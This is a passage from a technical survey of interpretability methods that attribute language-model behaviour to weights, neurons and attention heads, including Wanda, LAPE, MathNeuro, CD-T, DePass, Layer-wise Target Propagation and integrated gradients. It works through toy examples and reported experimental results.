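The models kept most of their accuracy without the half of their weights that Wanda scored lowest, which is good evidence that low-scoring weights matter little to accuracy. But attribution relies on the highest-scoring weights, which the pruning experiments did not remove.

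Wanda pruning also compares weights more narrowly than attribution does. Sun and colleagues rank each weight only against the others in its row, all of which feed the same output. Later layers act on the combined contributions of these weights, so leaving those layers out distorts the ranking less. On language models this worked better than ranking across a whole layer, but on image classifiers they saw no such advantage. A method that looks for the top weights in a layer has to compare weights that feed different outputs, and those outputs may differ greatly in how much they matter to the rest of the model.

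### Scores from activations alone

Some methods leave the weights out and score neurons by when they are active. The best known is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, designed to find neurons that serve a particular language. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded $p^k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a given neuron's activation was above zero. They then divided these shares by their sum to get $\tilde p^k$, and computed the entropy

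$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde p^k \log \tilde p^k$$

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. With three languages, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the others has an entropy of 0.37. A neuron equally active in all three has an entropy of 1.10. A neuron active on 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.37, because the division removes the overall level of activity. Tang and colleagues therefore kept only neurons whose activation probability passed a threshold in at least one language (0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2), and chose the 1% with the lowest entropy.

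To test the selection, they set the chosen neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Most of the damage was to the language the neurons had been selected for. When they selected neurons by mean activation instead of activation probability, more of the damage was to other languages.

The separation was less clean when the model had to write answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 lowered its Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. But removing the Spanish neurons lowered its French score by 1.62 points, slightly more than the 1.50 it lost in Spanish.

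Part of the reason is the definition. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. About a quarter of the neurons Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same, which they attributed to the characters the two languages share. In one example, the model without its Simplified Chinese neurons answered in Traditional Chinese characters mixed with English.

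That example fits the thesis of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE. A "Chinese neuron" may respond to a set of written characters rather than to the language. An activation-based score cannot distinguish these cases unless script and language vary separately in the texts, for instance because the same language appears in two scripts.

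LAPE also found only 836 English neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for every other language. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer neurons for its dominant language. Another possibility is that the model uses its English neurons for all languages, which would give them high entropy and cause LAPE to miss them.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The survey by Zhang and colleagues recommends scores based on activation size only as a first screen before interventions, partly because the relevant parts of the model stay inactive if the data set doesn't bring out the behaviour.

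### Searching the weights without running the model

In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) used no activations. They took the embedding of a word such as "CEO" and computed its cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, with every row of $W_1$ (a neuron's incoming weights) and every column of $W_2$ (its outgoing weights) in every layer. The method assumes that these weight vectors belong to the same space as the embeddings. This assumption is plausible because all layers read from and add to one residual stream, but it ignores biases and layer normalisation.

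To test it, they removed the rows of $W_1$ closest to "CEO" and asked the models to name the chief executives of large American companies, with questions about capital cities as a control. The table gives the accuracy after removing 2% of the rows.

| Model | CEOs, closest rows removed | CEOs, random rows removed | Capitals, closest rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355M) | 41.4% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
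| OPT-6.7B | 7.2% | 86.6% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13.6% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| BLOOM-176B | 15.0% | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Except in GPT-NeoX, this is surprisingly selective for a method that never runs the model. It is less clear what the rows do. A neuron whose incoming weights resemble the embedding of "CEO" may well respond to that word in the question, so removing it could stop the model from identifying what it has to name while leaving the names themselves intact.

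The search also needs a word that stands for the behaviour. "CEO" is a good label for a set of facts, but a broad skill has no obvious label. For arithmetic, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues searched for the token "0". This worked on BLOOM-176B and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, but less well on GPT-NeoX.

### Subtracting a contrast set

The Wanda score can be applied to broad skills because it can use examples instead of a label. But it ranks any weight with a large input highly, and many inputs are large on every kind of text. When Christ and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest on mathematics problems, the models lost their other abilities too. Their method, MathNeuro, is designed to correct this by also scoring the weights on a contrast set of ordinary language tasks.

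The procedure has three steps:

1. For each weight, compute the Wanda score on every example separately and add up the results. Do this once for the mathematics examples and once for the contrast examples:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j^k\rVert_2$$

2. In each layer, list the top $K\%$ of weights by mathematics score and the top $K\%$ by contrast score.
3. Keep the weights that are on the mathematics list and not on the contrast list.

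In the three-weight example, suppose the contrast input is $(0, 0, 1)$ and the cut-off is a score of 2 instead of a percentage. On the behaviour's own input the scores are 2, 2 and 3, so all three weights meet the cut-off. On the contrast input they are 0, 0 and 3, so only $c$ does. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first leaves $a$ and $b$, which is the right answer.

The method gives the right answer only if the contrast set is well chosen. With the contrast input $(1, 0, 1)$, the contrast list contains $a$ and $c$, so only $b$ is left, although $a$ is just as capable of producing the behaviour. With $(1, 5, 0)$, the method discards both of the weights that matter and keeps $c$. Subtraction removes $c$ only if the contrast examples happen to activate its input, and does not test whether $c$ is relevant.

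Solving a word problem requires reading it, so weights that serve both reading and arithmetic are necessary for the behaviour. MathNeuro discards these weights because they score highly on both sets. At best, it returns only the weights that the model uses for mathematics and not for ordinary language tasks. That suits someone who wants to damage the model's mathematical ability and spare everything else, but a full account of how the model solves the problems would have to include the discarded weights.

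Subtraction also has a less obvious effect, which follows from the formula. A weight has the same size in both scores, so the two scores differ only in how large the weight's input is. Write $A_j$ for the summed norms of input $j$ on mathematics and $B_j$ for the same quantity on the contrast set, and let $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ be the layer's cut-off scores for the two lists. MathNeuro then keeps the weights for which

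$$\frac{\tau_A}{A_j} < |W_{ij}| \le \frac{\tau_B}{B_j}$$

Among the weights on a given input, MathNeuro can keep the mid-sized ones and discard the largest. Suppose an input has size $A_j = 10$ on mathematics and $B_j = 5$ on the contrast texts, and both cut-offs are 10. The method then keeps weights with absolute values between 1 and 2. It discards a weight of 3 because its contrast score, 15, is above the cut-off, even though that weight contributes twice as much to the layer's output on mathematics as a weight of 1.5 and has the same ratio of mathematics score to contrast score.

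A ratio of the two scores would avoid this, but it would favour weights with tiny scores on both sets. LAPE has the same problem with rarely active neurons, which is why it needs its threshold.

### How MathNeuro performed

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They took mathematics examples from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and contrasting examples from either RACE, which tests reading comprehension, or MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They repeated each experiment five times, drawing 500 examples from each data set each time, and measured mathematical ability on the same 200 test problems.

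Subtraction confined most of the damage to mathematics. In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights made up 1.51% of the model with MMLU as the contrast set and 1.84% with RACE, which is at least 15 million weights in each case. They were spread fairly evenly over the layers, which Christ and colleagues take as a sign that mathematical ability is distributed throughout the model. However, the even spread is partly a result of the method, which selects the same percentage of weights from every layer before subtracting.

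There is little to remove when $K$ is very small, and nothing when it is 100%, because both lists then contain every weight and subtraction leaves none. In Llama 3.2 1B, the damage to mathematics grew until $K$ reached about 5% and began to shrink above 10%. Christ and colleagues tried eight values between 0.01% and 15% and reported the one that worked best, which was 15% for the smallest Llama and 1% for the largest. A user with a new behaviour would have to run a similar search. Reporting the best of eight results also makes the method look somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

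Removing the weights found with GSM8K also destroyed performance on three tests of mathematics in other forms, while most scores on five language and commonsense tests did not drop much. One of those five, a dialogue test, was uninformative because the models scored at chance whatever the researchers removed.

Some of the weights that appear specific to mathematics might instead keep long answers coherent. This would also explain the loss on GSM8K, which requires the model to write out a chain of reasoning, whereas RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an option. One of the further mathematics tests was multiple-choice and performance on it still collapsed, which counts against this explanation, but none of the non-mathematical tests required a long written answer.

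The second intervention strengthened the weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter one. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 4 to 17% in relative terms, or 3 to 6 percentage points (6 to 12 of the 200 problems), with almost no change on RACE or MMLU. These gains came after a search over both $K$ and the multiplier. The five repetitions used different calibration examples but the same test problems, so they do not show how much the gain would vary on other problems. Strengthening random weights also helped some of the models, though not consistently.

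MathNeuro can work from one mathematics example and one contrast example. Removing the weights identified this way still ruined GSM8K performance, but it hurt the other abilities more than removing the weights identified from 500 examples. With 100 or more examples, the weights identified from two random samples overlapped by about 95%.

Christ and colleagues compared MathNeuro with random selection, LAPE, and Wanda without subtraction. LAPE's results were erratic across models, perhaps because it had only three data sets to compare and because neurons switch on and off less cleanly for a broad skill than for a language.

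Random selection is a weak control here, as it is for whole components. A more demanding test would reverse the subtraction and remove the weights on the reading list that are not on the mathematics list. If the method separates the two abilities, removing them should damage reading and leave mathematics intact.

### Later uses

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to word problems in English, German, French and Hindi, using two Llama models and Qwen3 4B. They first removed quantitative subjects, such as algebra, physics and accounting, from MMLU. With those questions in the contrast set, the method could misclassify mathematics weights as general language weights and discard them.

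Pruning again hurt mathematics far more than the other abilities. To test whether a few weights were responsible, Shomali and colleagues removed random portions of the selected set. The damage was roughly proportional to the share removed and hardly depended on which weights they chose. A short list of the most important weights for mathematics would therefore explain very little of the behaviour in these models.

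Strengthening the weights worked less well than pruning them. In relative terms, the smallest model gained up to 9.7% in English, while the changes in the larger models ranged from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 2.4%. Where the 1-billion-parameter model improved, it mostly made fewer arithmetic errors and reasoned in much the same way as before.

However, when Shomali and colleagues removed about 16,000 selected weights from Qwen3 4B, its score on the English problems rose substantially. The rise nearly disappeared when they accepted any suitable number in the answer instead of requiring the prescribed format. Looking through the answers, they found that the pruned model followed the examples in the prompt more closely and wrote shorter solutions, which were less likely to hit the length limit. At least some of the "mathematics weights" in this model therefore affected how it presented its answers.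 Subtraction cannot separate format from subject, because the GSM8K solutions in the calibration set differ from the multiple-choice answers in both.

Other researchers have applied this method to safety. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) uses the Wanda score and the same kind of set difference to look for weights that matter more for safe responses than for general instruction-following.

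Christ and colleagues left gradient-based methods out of their baselines, arguing that gradients are too computationally demanding for large models. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a forward-only score is less accurate than a gradient-based one, or by how much. More recent work has begun to include both kinds of score. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wanda as a baseline together with SNIP, which uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if each weight were zero.

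## Splitting one forward pass into contributions

The Wanda score leaves out everything after a weight's own layer. One way to include the later layers without removing anything is to write the model's output as a sum of contributions from its components. This is exact for the last step of the computation, but earlier steps require assumptions about how to divide a nonlinear function's output among its inputs.

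### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can split a logit into one term per component. The model rescales the final vector of the stream and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, which gives the logit of $y$. If $u_y$ is that learned vector with the rescaling already multiplied in, then

$$\text{logit}_y = u_y \cdot h_0 + \sum_c u_y \cdot o_c$$

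where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$, a head or an MLP neuron (any biases add terms of their own). Direct logit attribution scores each component by its own term, $u_y \cdot o_c$. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights $(0.3, -0.1)$, and $u_y = (4, 1)$. The neuron then contributes $2 \times (1.2 - 0.1) = 2.2$ to the logit. For a logit difference, the researcher uses the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

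The terms add up exactly, and one forward pass gives all of them. But each term covers only the direct effect, meaning what the component adds to the final vector. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that this makes the scores less informative for early layers, which also act through the layers above them. A component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next word, because only attention moves information between tokens. In the three-weight example, if the cap at 1.5 is a later layer, every route from the weights to the metric passes through it, so all three weights have a direct effect of zero.

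### Freezing the network

To follow indirect effects, a researcher can record one forward pass and then hold fixed the quantities that make the network nonlinear.

- **Normalisation.** With its scale fixed, layer normalisation multiplies every contribution by the same factor.
- **Attention.** With the attention pattern fixed, a head's output is linear in the residual-stream vectors of the tokens it draws on.
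- **MLP neurons.** A gated neuron multiplies one linear function of the stream by a gate, which is a nonlinear function of another. With the gate fixed, the neuron is linear. For an ungated neuron, the quantity to fix is the ratio of its activation to the sum that enters it.

For this one input, the network is now a chain of linear maps, so a researcher can send each piece of the residual stream through the chain separately, and the results add up to the logit.

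Fixing the ratio for a neuron divides its activation among its sources in proportion to what each adds to the sum. In the three-weight example, the sum entering the cap is 4 and the output is 1.5, so the ratio is 0.375. Then $a$ and $b$ get $2 \times 0.375 = 0.75$ each and $c$ gets 0. These match the Shapley values in this case, but not for all inputs. With hidden values of 3 and 1, the proportional split gives 1.125 and 0.375, whereas the Shapley values are 1 and 0.5.

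The split also depends on how the network computes the function. If it computes the cap as $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - h_1 - h_2)$, the ReLU neuron outputs zero, so there is nothing to divide among its inputs. The constant 1.5 gets all the credit, and $a$ and $b$ get none, although the function is the same as before.

### Dividing every activation in two

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits the attention pattern instead of freezing it. Its method, CD-T, follows one source component at a time and divides every later activation into a relevant part $\beta$, which comes from the source, and an irrelevant part $\gamma$.

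1. At the source, usually an attention head, $\beta$ is the difference between its output and its mean output over a reference dataset, and $\gamma$ is the mean. This corresponds to mean ablation.
2. A linear layer transforms each part separately and divides its bias between them in proportion to their absolute sizes.
3. In a later attention head, the relevant scores are the product of the relevant queries and the relevant keys, and their softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights) is the relevant pattern. The relevant output is that pattern times the relevant values. The irrelevant part is whatever remains of the true output.

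Any product of a relevant and an irrelevant quantity therefore counts as irrelevant. If we apply the softmax rule to the cap in the three-weight network, $a$ gets $\min(2, 1.5) = 1.5$ when it is the source, leaving nothing for the rest. $b$ also gets 1.5 when it is the source. The two scores add up to twice the metric because CD-T separates relevant from irrelevant quantities anew for each source. The scores may be useful for finding parts that are each sufficient, but they are not shares of the output.

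Hsu and colleagues assemble a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) by first finding the heads most relevant to the output. They then find the heads most relevant to those, measured by the size of $\beta$ relative to $\gamma$, and work back through the model, pruning heads that do not help. Because the measure ignores sign, it also picks up heads that work against the right answer.

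They tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. Two of the tasks used GPT-2 small. One was indirect object identification, which uses the two-name sentences described earlier, and in the other the model completes a year that has to be later than another. In the third task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts variable names in Python documentation. They compared CD-T with ACDC, which prunes connections by activation patching, and EAP, which uses attribution patching.

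CD-T separated the heads in the hand-made circuits from the others with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head from outside it. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP, which is gradient-based, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate. When heads were added in order of their scores, CD-T also needed fewer heads than EAP to reach the full model's performance, but the hand-made circuits did better than either at the same size.

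CD-T circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, including much larger ones. The abstract describes them as "80% more faithful than random circuits", which is easy to misread. A circuit can also score close to the full model on an average metric while giving many wrong answers. On the documentation task, the CD-T circuit scored 3.24 on the logit metric against 3.66 for the full model, but it predicted the right variable in only 57% of the examples, while the full model did so in all of them.

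CD-T takes about as much computation as a forward pass for each source, so its total computation grows with the number of components, as with single removal. The experiments covered only attention heads. Following each MLP neuron separately would take much longer because there are far more of them.

### Keeping only the largest terms

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid a separate pass for each component by working down from the output. At each step they take a vector $y$ that is a sum of terms $z_1 + \dots + z_m$ and score each term by how close it is to the total:

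$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A term's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the terms. The method keeps the terms above a threshold, then repeats the process on the vectors those terms came from. It holds attention weights and normalisation scales fixed and treats the output of a whole MLP block as one term, so it needs no rule for dividing an MLP nonlinearity.

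In one dimension, terms of 6 and 4 get 60% and 40% of the importance. Terms of 12 and −2 have the same total but get 100% and 0%, because the rule gives no importance to any term that points away from the sum. The rule also measures closeness to the whole residual stream, including parts that don't affect the behaviour metric.

On the two-name and year tasks, the routes through GPT-2 small included the heads that earlier patching work had found, along with several heads that were active on almost every prompt. Those general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt. Processing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with a published 8 minutes for ACDC. *The Same But Different* (2024) uses both Information Flow Routes and path patching, a form of activation patching, to study multilingual models. It notes that Information Flow Routes works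 without matched prompts but tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

Because the method doesn't need matched prompts, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, the most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on web text. A contrast set is meant to reveal similar differences. However, the result only shows where contributions are large and doesn't establish what the model would lose without those heads.

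### Dividing a neuron among many sources

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, go inside the MLP. They write each token's residual stream as a sum of $M$ vectors, for instance one for each head in a layer and one for everything else. They then send all $M$ vectors through the remaining layers with the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. At each MLP neuron, they compute how much each vector adds to the sum entering the neuron, $s_1, \dots, s_M$, and give source $m$ the share

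$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{s_{m'}}}$$

of the neuron's activation. The source's vector grows by that share times the neuron's outgoing weights. At the end, the dot product with $u_y$ gives each source's contribution to the logit.

Because the shares sum to one, the $M$ vectors always add up to the true residual stream. This would hold even if the shares were picked at random, as long as they summed to one, so it does not guarantee faithfulness, although Hong and colleagues present it as a guarantee.

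In the three-weight example, the sources put 2, 2 and 0 into the cap. The shares are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so $a$ and $b$ get 0.70 each, and $c$ gets 0.10 even though it contributes nothing. The problem gets worse with more sources. If one source contributes 2 and a thousand others contribute 0, the first gets less than 1% of the credit.

The scores therefore depend on how the researcher groups the sources. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two tokens that spell "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately but 6.38 when treated as one word. Under a proportional split, the word would score their sum, 7.43.

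Even so, the softmax rule did better than the proportional rule on factual prompts in Llama 2 7B. Removing the 10% of input tokens that scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer by 81% with the softmax rule and by 59% with the proportional rule. A likely reason is that proportional shares can become very large when sources cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so their proportional shares are 10 and −9, whereas softmax shares stay between 0 and 1.

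Hong and colleagues removed attention heads and neurons in order of their scores on the two-name task and on factual questions. Removing the highest-scoring components reduced accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by attribution patching or activation size, and removing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it less than removing those ranked lowest by these methods.

DePass does roughly $M$ times the work of an ordinary forward pass because it carries $M$ vectors, though it is described as a single decomposed pass. When Jantsch and colleagues timed it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DePass and activation patching each took 14.9 seconds on a set of short factual prompts and about an hour and a half on longer reading-comprehension passages.

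### Sending the target backwards

If the frozen network is linear, the order of multiplication can change. With $F$ standing for all the frozen layers above a component and $o_c$ for the component's output,

$$u_y \cdot (F o_c) = (F^\top u_y) \cdot o_c$$

Computing the left side requires propagating every component's output forward, while computing the right side requires propagating only one vector, $u_y$, backward and then taking one dot product per component. Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), uses the right side, so it scores every head and neuron in a single backward pass. On the tasks above, it took 5 seconds and 129 seconds.

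LTP also relaxes the freezing. In a gated neuron, half the credit passes through the gate and half through the linear part it multiplies. In an attention head, half passes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. For attention, LTP uses a linear approximation to the softmax taken from AttnLRP, a gradient-based method.

These rules are explicit matrix products on stored activations, so a program can apply them without automatic differentiation. LTP still requires a backward pass, however, and in practice it is close to backpropagation through a partly frozen model. Jantsch and colleagues derive the rules by differentiating a simplified version of the network. The backward pass needs the activations of every layer, so peak memory on the short prompts was slightly higher than for activation patching (21.6 GB against 21.0 GB).

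LTP was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ranking the heads and neurons, then either removing the top-ranked ones (disruption) or keeping only those (recovery), while varying how many were removed or kept. The table gives the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, both based on the probability of the right answer.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Two-name task |
|---|---|---|
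| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Plain gradient | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Information Flow Routes | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Size of each component's output | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads only, by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Disruption was below 1 for every ranking except the random one, so removing the top components ruined the answer even when a crude measure chose them. Nearly all the differences between rankings come from recovery. Recovery can exceed 100 because the answer can be more probable with only the top-ranked components than in the full model, which also includes components that oppose it. A score of 123.5 is therefore good evidence that LTP finds components that support the answer, but a circuit that faithfully reproduced the model would not score above 100. The heads-only baseline did better on the two-name task, where it beat LTP by 82 to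 55 on Qwen3 4B.

A comparison with activation patching avoids the problem of overshooting. Across all 1,024 heads on the two-name task, LTP's scores correlated at 0.80 with the patching effects, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same in both. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise.

### What a frozen attention pattern hides

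Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a token with value 10 and the rest to a token with value 0, so it outputs 9. Without an earlier component that shifts its attention towards the first token, the head would divide its attention evenly and output 5. Removing that component therefore lowers the output by 4, but a method that freezes the attention pattern gives the component no credit unless it also changed the values.

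CD-T also misses a source's effect on a later head if the source affects only that head's queries, even though CD-T does not freeze the attention pattern. The relevant part of the head's values is then zero, and so is its product with any pattern. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless recovered three heads that, according to the manual analysis of the two-name task, work by redirecting the attention of later heads. Under CD-T's equations, the scores of those three heads can only have come from what they also passed into the later heads' values.

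Changing LTP's weights gives some idea of how much this matters. On the two-name task, sending all the attention credit through the values, which amounts to freezing the attention patterns, lowered the component score from 88 to 29.

The division of credit inside the MLP matters as much. Varying the share that passes through the gate moved the same score between 45 and 153. Sending 90% through the gate gave the best result, but when Jantsch and colleagues scored the words of film reviews instead, about 60% worked best. They kept an even split as a compromise. A researcher studying a new behaviour cannot know the right setting without running removal tests, which these methods are meant to replace.

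### From components back to weights

None of the experiments above ranks individual weights. The simplest way to score them is to give every weight in a component that component's score. Thousands of weights in a neuron, or millions in a head, would then share one number. Hong and colleagues remove a head by zeroing its combined value and output matrices, which tests the head as a whole, so it cannot show which entries matter. Where heads share key and value matrices, zeroing the shared matrices to remove one head would also damage the others.

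The frozen network does allow a finer division. The sum entering neuron $j$ consists of one term $W_{jk}x_k$ per incoming weight, and the proportional rule gives that weight

$$\frac{W_{jk}\,x_k}{\sum_{k'} W_{jk'}\,x_{k'}} \times \text{score of neuron } j$$

This score ignores the bias. Like the Wanda score, it multiplies a weight by its input, but it keeps the sign and accounts for whether the neuron affects the output. It still has the problem with cancelling terms, which should be worse here because a neuron sums thousands of terms of both signs. The same credit can also go to the neuron's outgoing weights, so adding the scores of incoming and outgoing weights would count it twice.

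In attention heads, each contribution is a product of an entry of $W_V$ and an entry of $W_O$, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two. With the attention patterns frozen, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ get no score, even when the behaviour depends heavily on where the head attends.

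## Gradient attribution and its relation to forward-only scores

Splitting a forward pass into contributions requires a rule for dividing credit at each nonlinearity. Backpropagation needs no such rule because it uses the derivative of each operation. One backward pass gives the derivative of the behaviour metric with respect to every weight, and multiplying each derivative by its weight estimates the effect of removing that weight. For a single token, this estimate is the Wanda score multiplied by one extra factor.

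### Weight times gradient

If we change one weight slightly and hold the others fixed, the metric moves roughly along a straight line. Extending that line to the point where the weight is zero gives

$$m(\theta \text{ with } W_{ij}=0) \approx m(\theta) - W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The removal effect is therefore approximately $W_{ij}\,\partial m/\partial W_{ij}$. The pruning method SNIP ranks weights by the absolute value of this product, with the loss as the metric. Mozer and Smolensky's dial leads to the same formula if each weight, rather than each unit, has a dial.

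The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes as the weight goes to zero. If $m = w^2$ and $w = 3$, removing the weight lowers the metric by 9, but the estimate is $3 \times 6 = 18$. If the metric is flat near the trained value and falls only as the weight gets closer to zero, the estimate is zero however large the true effect is.

Like the squared error in Mozer and Smolensky's test, the loss can be a poor choice of metric. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. The size of this slope is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Examples where the model gives the correct token a high probability therefore contribute least to the scores, even though they are often the clearest cases of the behaviour. A logit difference doesn't have this problem, because its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is always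 1.

### The factor that Wanda leaves out

In a linear layer, $W_{ij}$ affects the metric only through output $i$, which is $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. Write $\delta_i$ for $\partial m/\partial z_i$, the sensitivity of the metric to that output. On one token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j, \qquad \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| = |W_{ij}|\cdot|x_j|\cdot|\delta_i|$$

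The first two factors are the Wanda score for one token, and the third accounts for everything after the layer.

All the weights in row $i$ share the same $\delta_i$, so on a single token, weight×gradient and Wanda rank the weights within a row identically if $\delta_i$ is not zero. In that case, leaving out the gradient does not affect Sun and colleagues' row-by-row comparison. If $\delta_i$ is zero, for example because the inputs to a ReLU neuron sum to −20, weight×gradient gives every weight in the row a score of zero.

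Gradient attribution and Wanda can rank weights from different rows differently. A weight that contributes 3 to an output with a sensitivity of 0.01 matters less than a weight that contributes 0.5 to an output with a sensitivity of 1, but Wanda gives the first weight a score six times higher. MathNeuro can misrank weights in this way because it compares them across a whole layer.

With several tokens, Wanda and weight×gradient can rank weights differently even within a row, because the gradient is the sum $\sum_t \delta_i^{(t)}x_j^{(t)}$. Suppose two weights in a row are both 1. Over two tokens, the first weight's inputs are 1 and 0, and the second weight's inputs are 0 and 3. Their Wanda scores are 1 and 3. If $\delta_i$ is 1 on the first token and 0.1 on the second, their weight×gradient scores are 1 and 0.3, which reverses the order.

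Terms in the sum can also cancel. If an input is 1 on both tokens and $\delta_i$ is 1 on the first and −1 on the second, the gradient is zero, while the Wanda score is 1.41. When the metric is a total over both tokens, zero may be the right answer, since removing the weight helps on one token as much as it hurts on the other. But a researcher looking for weights that affect the metric on each token would miss this one. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging avoids cancellation between examples but not within them.

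The sensitivity also makes the score depend on the behaviour metric, which should help with contrast sets. If an input is equally large on arithmetic and on ordinary text, MathNeuro cannot distinguish its uses, but the gradient can be large on one set and small on the other.

If we ignore the bias, summing $W_{ij}x_j\delta_i$ over a neuron's incoming weights gives $z_i\delta_i$. Weight×gradient is therefore the proportional rule for dividing a neuron score of $z_i\delta_i$ among those weights. Backpropagation also gives scores to $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because it does not freeze the attention patterns.

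### A score for the whole output

Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, use a score that sits between Wanda and weight×gradient:

$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i\rVert_2\cdot|W_{ij}|\cdot|x_j|$$

Here $J_i$ is the vector of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to $z_i$, so its norm measures how much the output as a whole responds to changes in $z_i$. The score includes downstream sensitivity but no behaviour metric, so a weight that strongly affects logits unrelated to arithmetic can score high on arithmetic problems.

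Computing $J_i$ directly would take one backward pass per output. Hwang and colleagues instead multiply each output by a random sign and backpropagate from the sum. The squared gradient for weight $i$ has expected value $\lVert J_i\rVert_2^2$, so one pass gives an estimate for every weight. In practice they average absolute values instead of squares, because squaring small numbers can round them to zero in low-precision arithmetic. They use eight sets of signs on each of 64 texts that the model generates from random tokens. The resulting ranking of weights correlated at 0.89 with one from real questions, so the choice of texts seems to matter little when the score is for the model's output in general.

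To protect a model's existing abilities during fine-tuning, Hwang and colleagues freeze the highest-scoring weights and train only the others. With a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, ordinary fine-tuning on an image-recognition task reduced average accuracy on earlier tasks from about 62% to 13.8%. Freezing the top-scoring half of the weights kept it at 47.5%, and freezing a random half kept it at 39.2%. When they froze 90% of the weights, the figures were 56.6% and 54.5% respectively. Most of the protection came from freezing weights at all, and choosing them by score added 2 to 10 percentage points. Like the pruning results for Wanda, these results are better evidence that the low-scoring weights are safe to change than that the high-scoring ones produce any particular behaviour.

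### Integrated gradients

In the three-weight example, the sum entering the cap is 4, well above 1.5. A small change to any weight leaves the metric at 1.5, so all three gradients are zero, and so are the weight×gradient scores.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a path instead of measuring it at one point. If the path scales all the weights together from zero to their trained values, the score is

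$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = W_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}}\bigg|_{\text{weights } t\theta}\,dt$$

At position $t$ on the path, the sum entering the cap is $4t$, which reaches 1.5 at $t = 0.375$. Before that point, the slope is 1 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, and after it both slopes are zero. The scores are therefore $2 \times 1 \times 0.375 = 0.75$ for $a$ and $0.4 \times 5 \times 0.375 = 0.75$ for $b$. The slope for $c$ is zero everywhere, so its score is zero. The scores always add up to the difference in the metric between the two ends of the path, which is 1.5 here.

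| Score | Uses backpropagation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight×gradient | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanda | No | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

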